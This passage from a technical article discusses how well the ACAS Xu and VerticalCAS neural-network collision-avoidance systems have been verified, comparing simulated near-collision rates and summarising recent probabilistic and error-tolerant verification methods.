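The model also omits sensor error. Enlarging each cell when listing its advisories, as Julian and Kochenderfer did, could account for it without changing the rest of the calculation. The result would cover random pilot responses and any bounded measurement error together, but the longer lists of advisories would raise the limit.

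### The estimate of one in 10,000

The prototype's developers had already estimated the probability of an NMAC by simulation, with varied encounters and sensor noise. Bak and Tran report an estimate of about one in 10,000 and associate it with 1.5 million encounters. In their original paper, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen used those encounters to test the single large network. The array of 45 small networks came later and was tested separately.

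| System | Encounters | NMACs per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 1.5 million | 1.546 |
| One large network | 1.5 million | 1.272 |
| Updated table | 10 million | 1.472 |
| 45 networks, first version | 10 million | 1.846 |
| 45 networks, smoother training data | 10 million | 1.564 |
| 45 networks, final version | 10 million | 1.451 |

The first version of the 45 networks was about 25% worse than the table. Two changes to the training data removed the difference. The public networks are slightly wider than these, so even the last row may not exactly describe the networks others have verified.

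The 6.05% limit for VerticalCAS is about 400 times the final simulated rate. This does not mean the vertical networks are more dangerous, because the limit applies to the worst starting state and the simulated rate is an average over many encounters. The two studies also used different networks, manoeuvres and pilot models.

The effect of noise is equally difficult to isolate. Bak and Tran's noise-free rate at equal altitude was roughly a thirteenth of the developers' rate, but Bak and Tran sampled encounters uniformly, whereas the developers used a statistical model of how aircraft fly. Running the same encounters with and without noise would give a fair comparison.

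### Work since 2024

Some recent studies calculate probabilities for the prototype networks, but only for one network run at a time. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) varies the first two inputs by up to 5% of their full range around 25 randomly chosen states. Its program bounds the probability of each advisory in 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes reported for an older tool. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability that a network selects COC where a property forbids it, mostly more tightly than an earlier method based on star sets.

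These results don't give the probability of an NMAC, because the chance of a second wrong advisory depends on where the first one has taken the aircraft. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) treats closed-loop systems in general, modeling sensor error as a disturbance to the state and assigning probabilities to whole trajectories.

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives a method for proving safety for unlimited time with bounded errors in every cycle. It mainly addresses rounding error on cheap, low-precision hardware, but the same method covers errors in sensing and actuation. The paper treats the problem as a game in which Demon chooses the control action and Angel chooses the errors. The controller is safe if Demon has a strategy that works against every error within the limits.

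Their example is a robot at a distance p from a wall. It chooses a new speed v towards the wall every T seconds and can't reverse. With exact control, it is safe if p − Tv is never negative. But once the robot is touching the wall, even a speed error of 0.1 ft/s makes it collide, and stopping earlier only postpones the problem because the error can recur in every cycle. If the robot can reverse, it can stay safe by choosing v so that

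p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0

where δ is the largest possible speed error. At the wall, the robot must command a speed of at least δ away from it.

A safety rule can be correct with exact numbers but fail with any error, however small. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert found this flaw in one of the rules that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer had used for one car following another. The rule for vertical collision avoidance did tolerate limited errors. If a rule tolerates some error, a verifier can check whether the network obeys it for every input and every error within the limits.

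This check is stricter than the check with exact numbers, so the six VerticalCAS networks that had already failed in level-intruder encounters can't pass it either. The check also needs a safety rule to start from, which is much harder to derive for turns. No comparable proof with recurring sensor error appears to have been published for the ACAS Xu turn networks.
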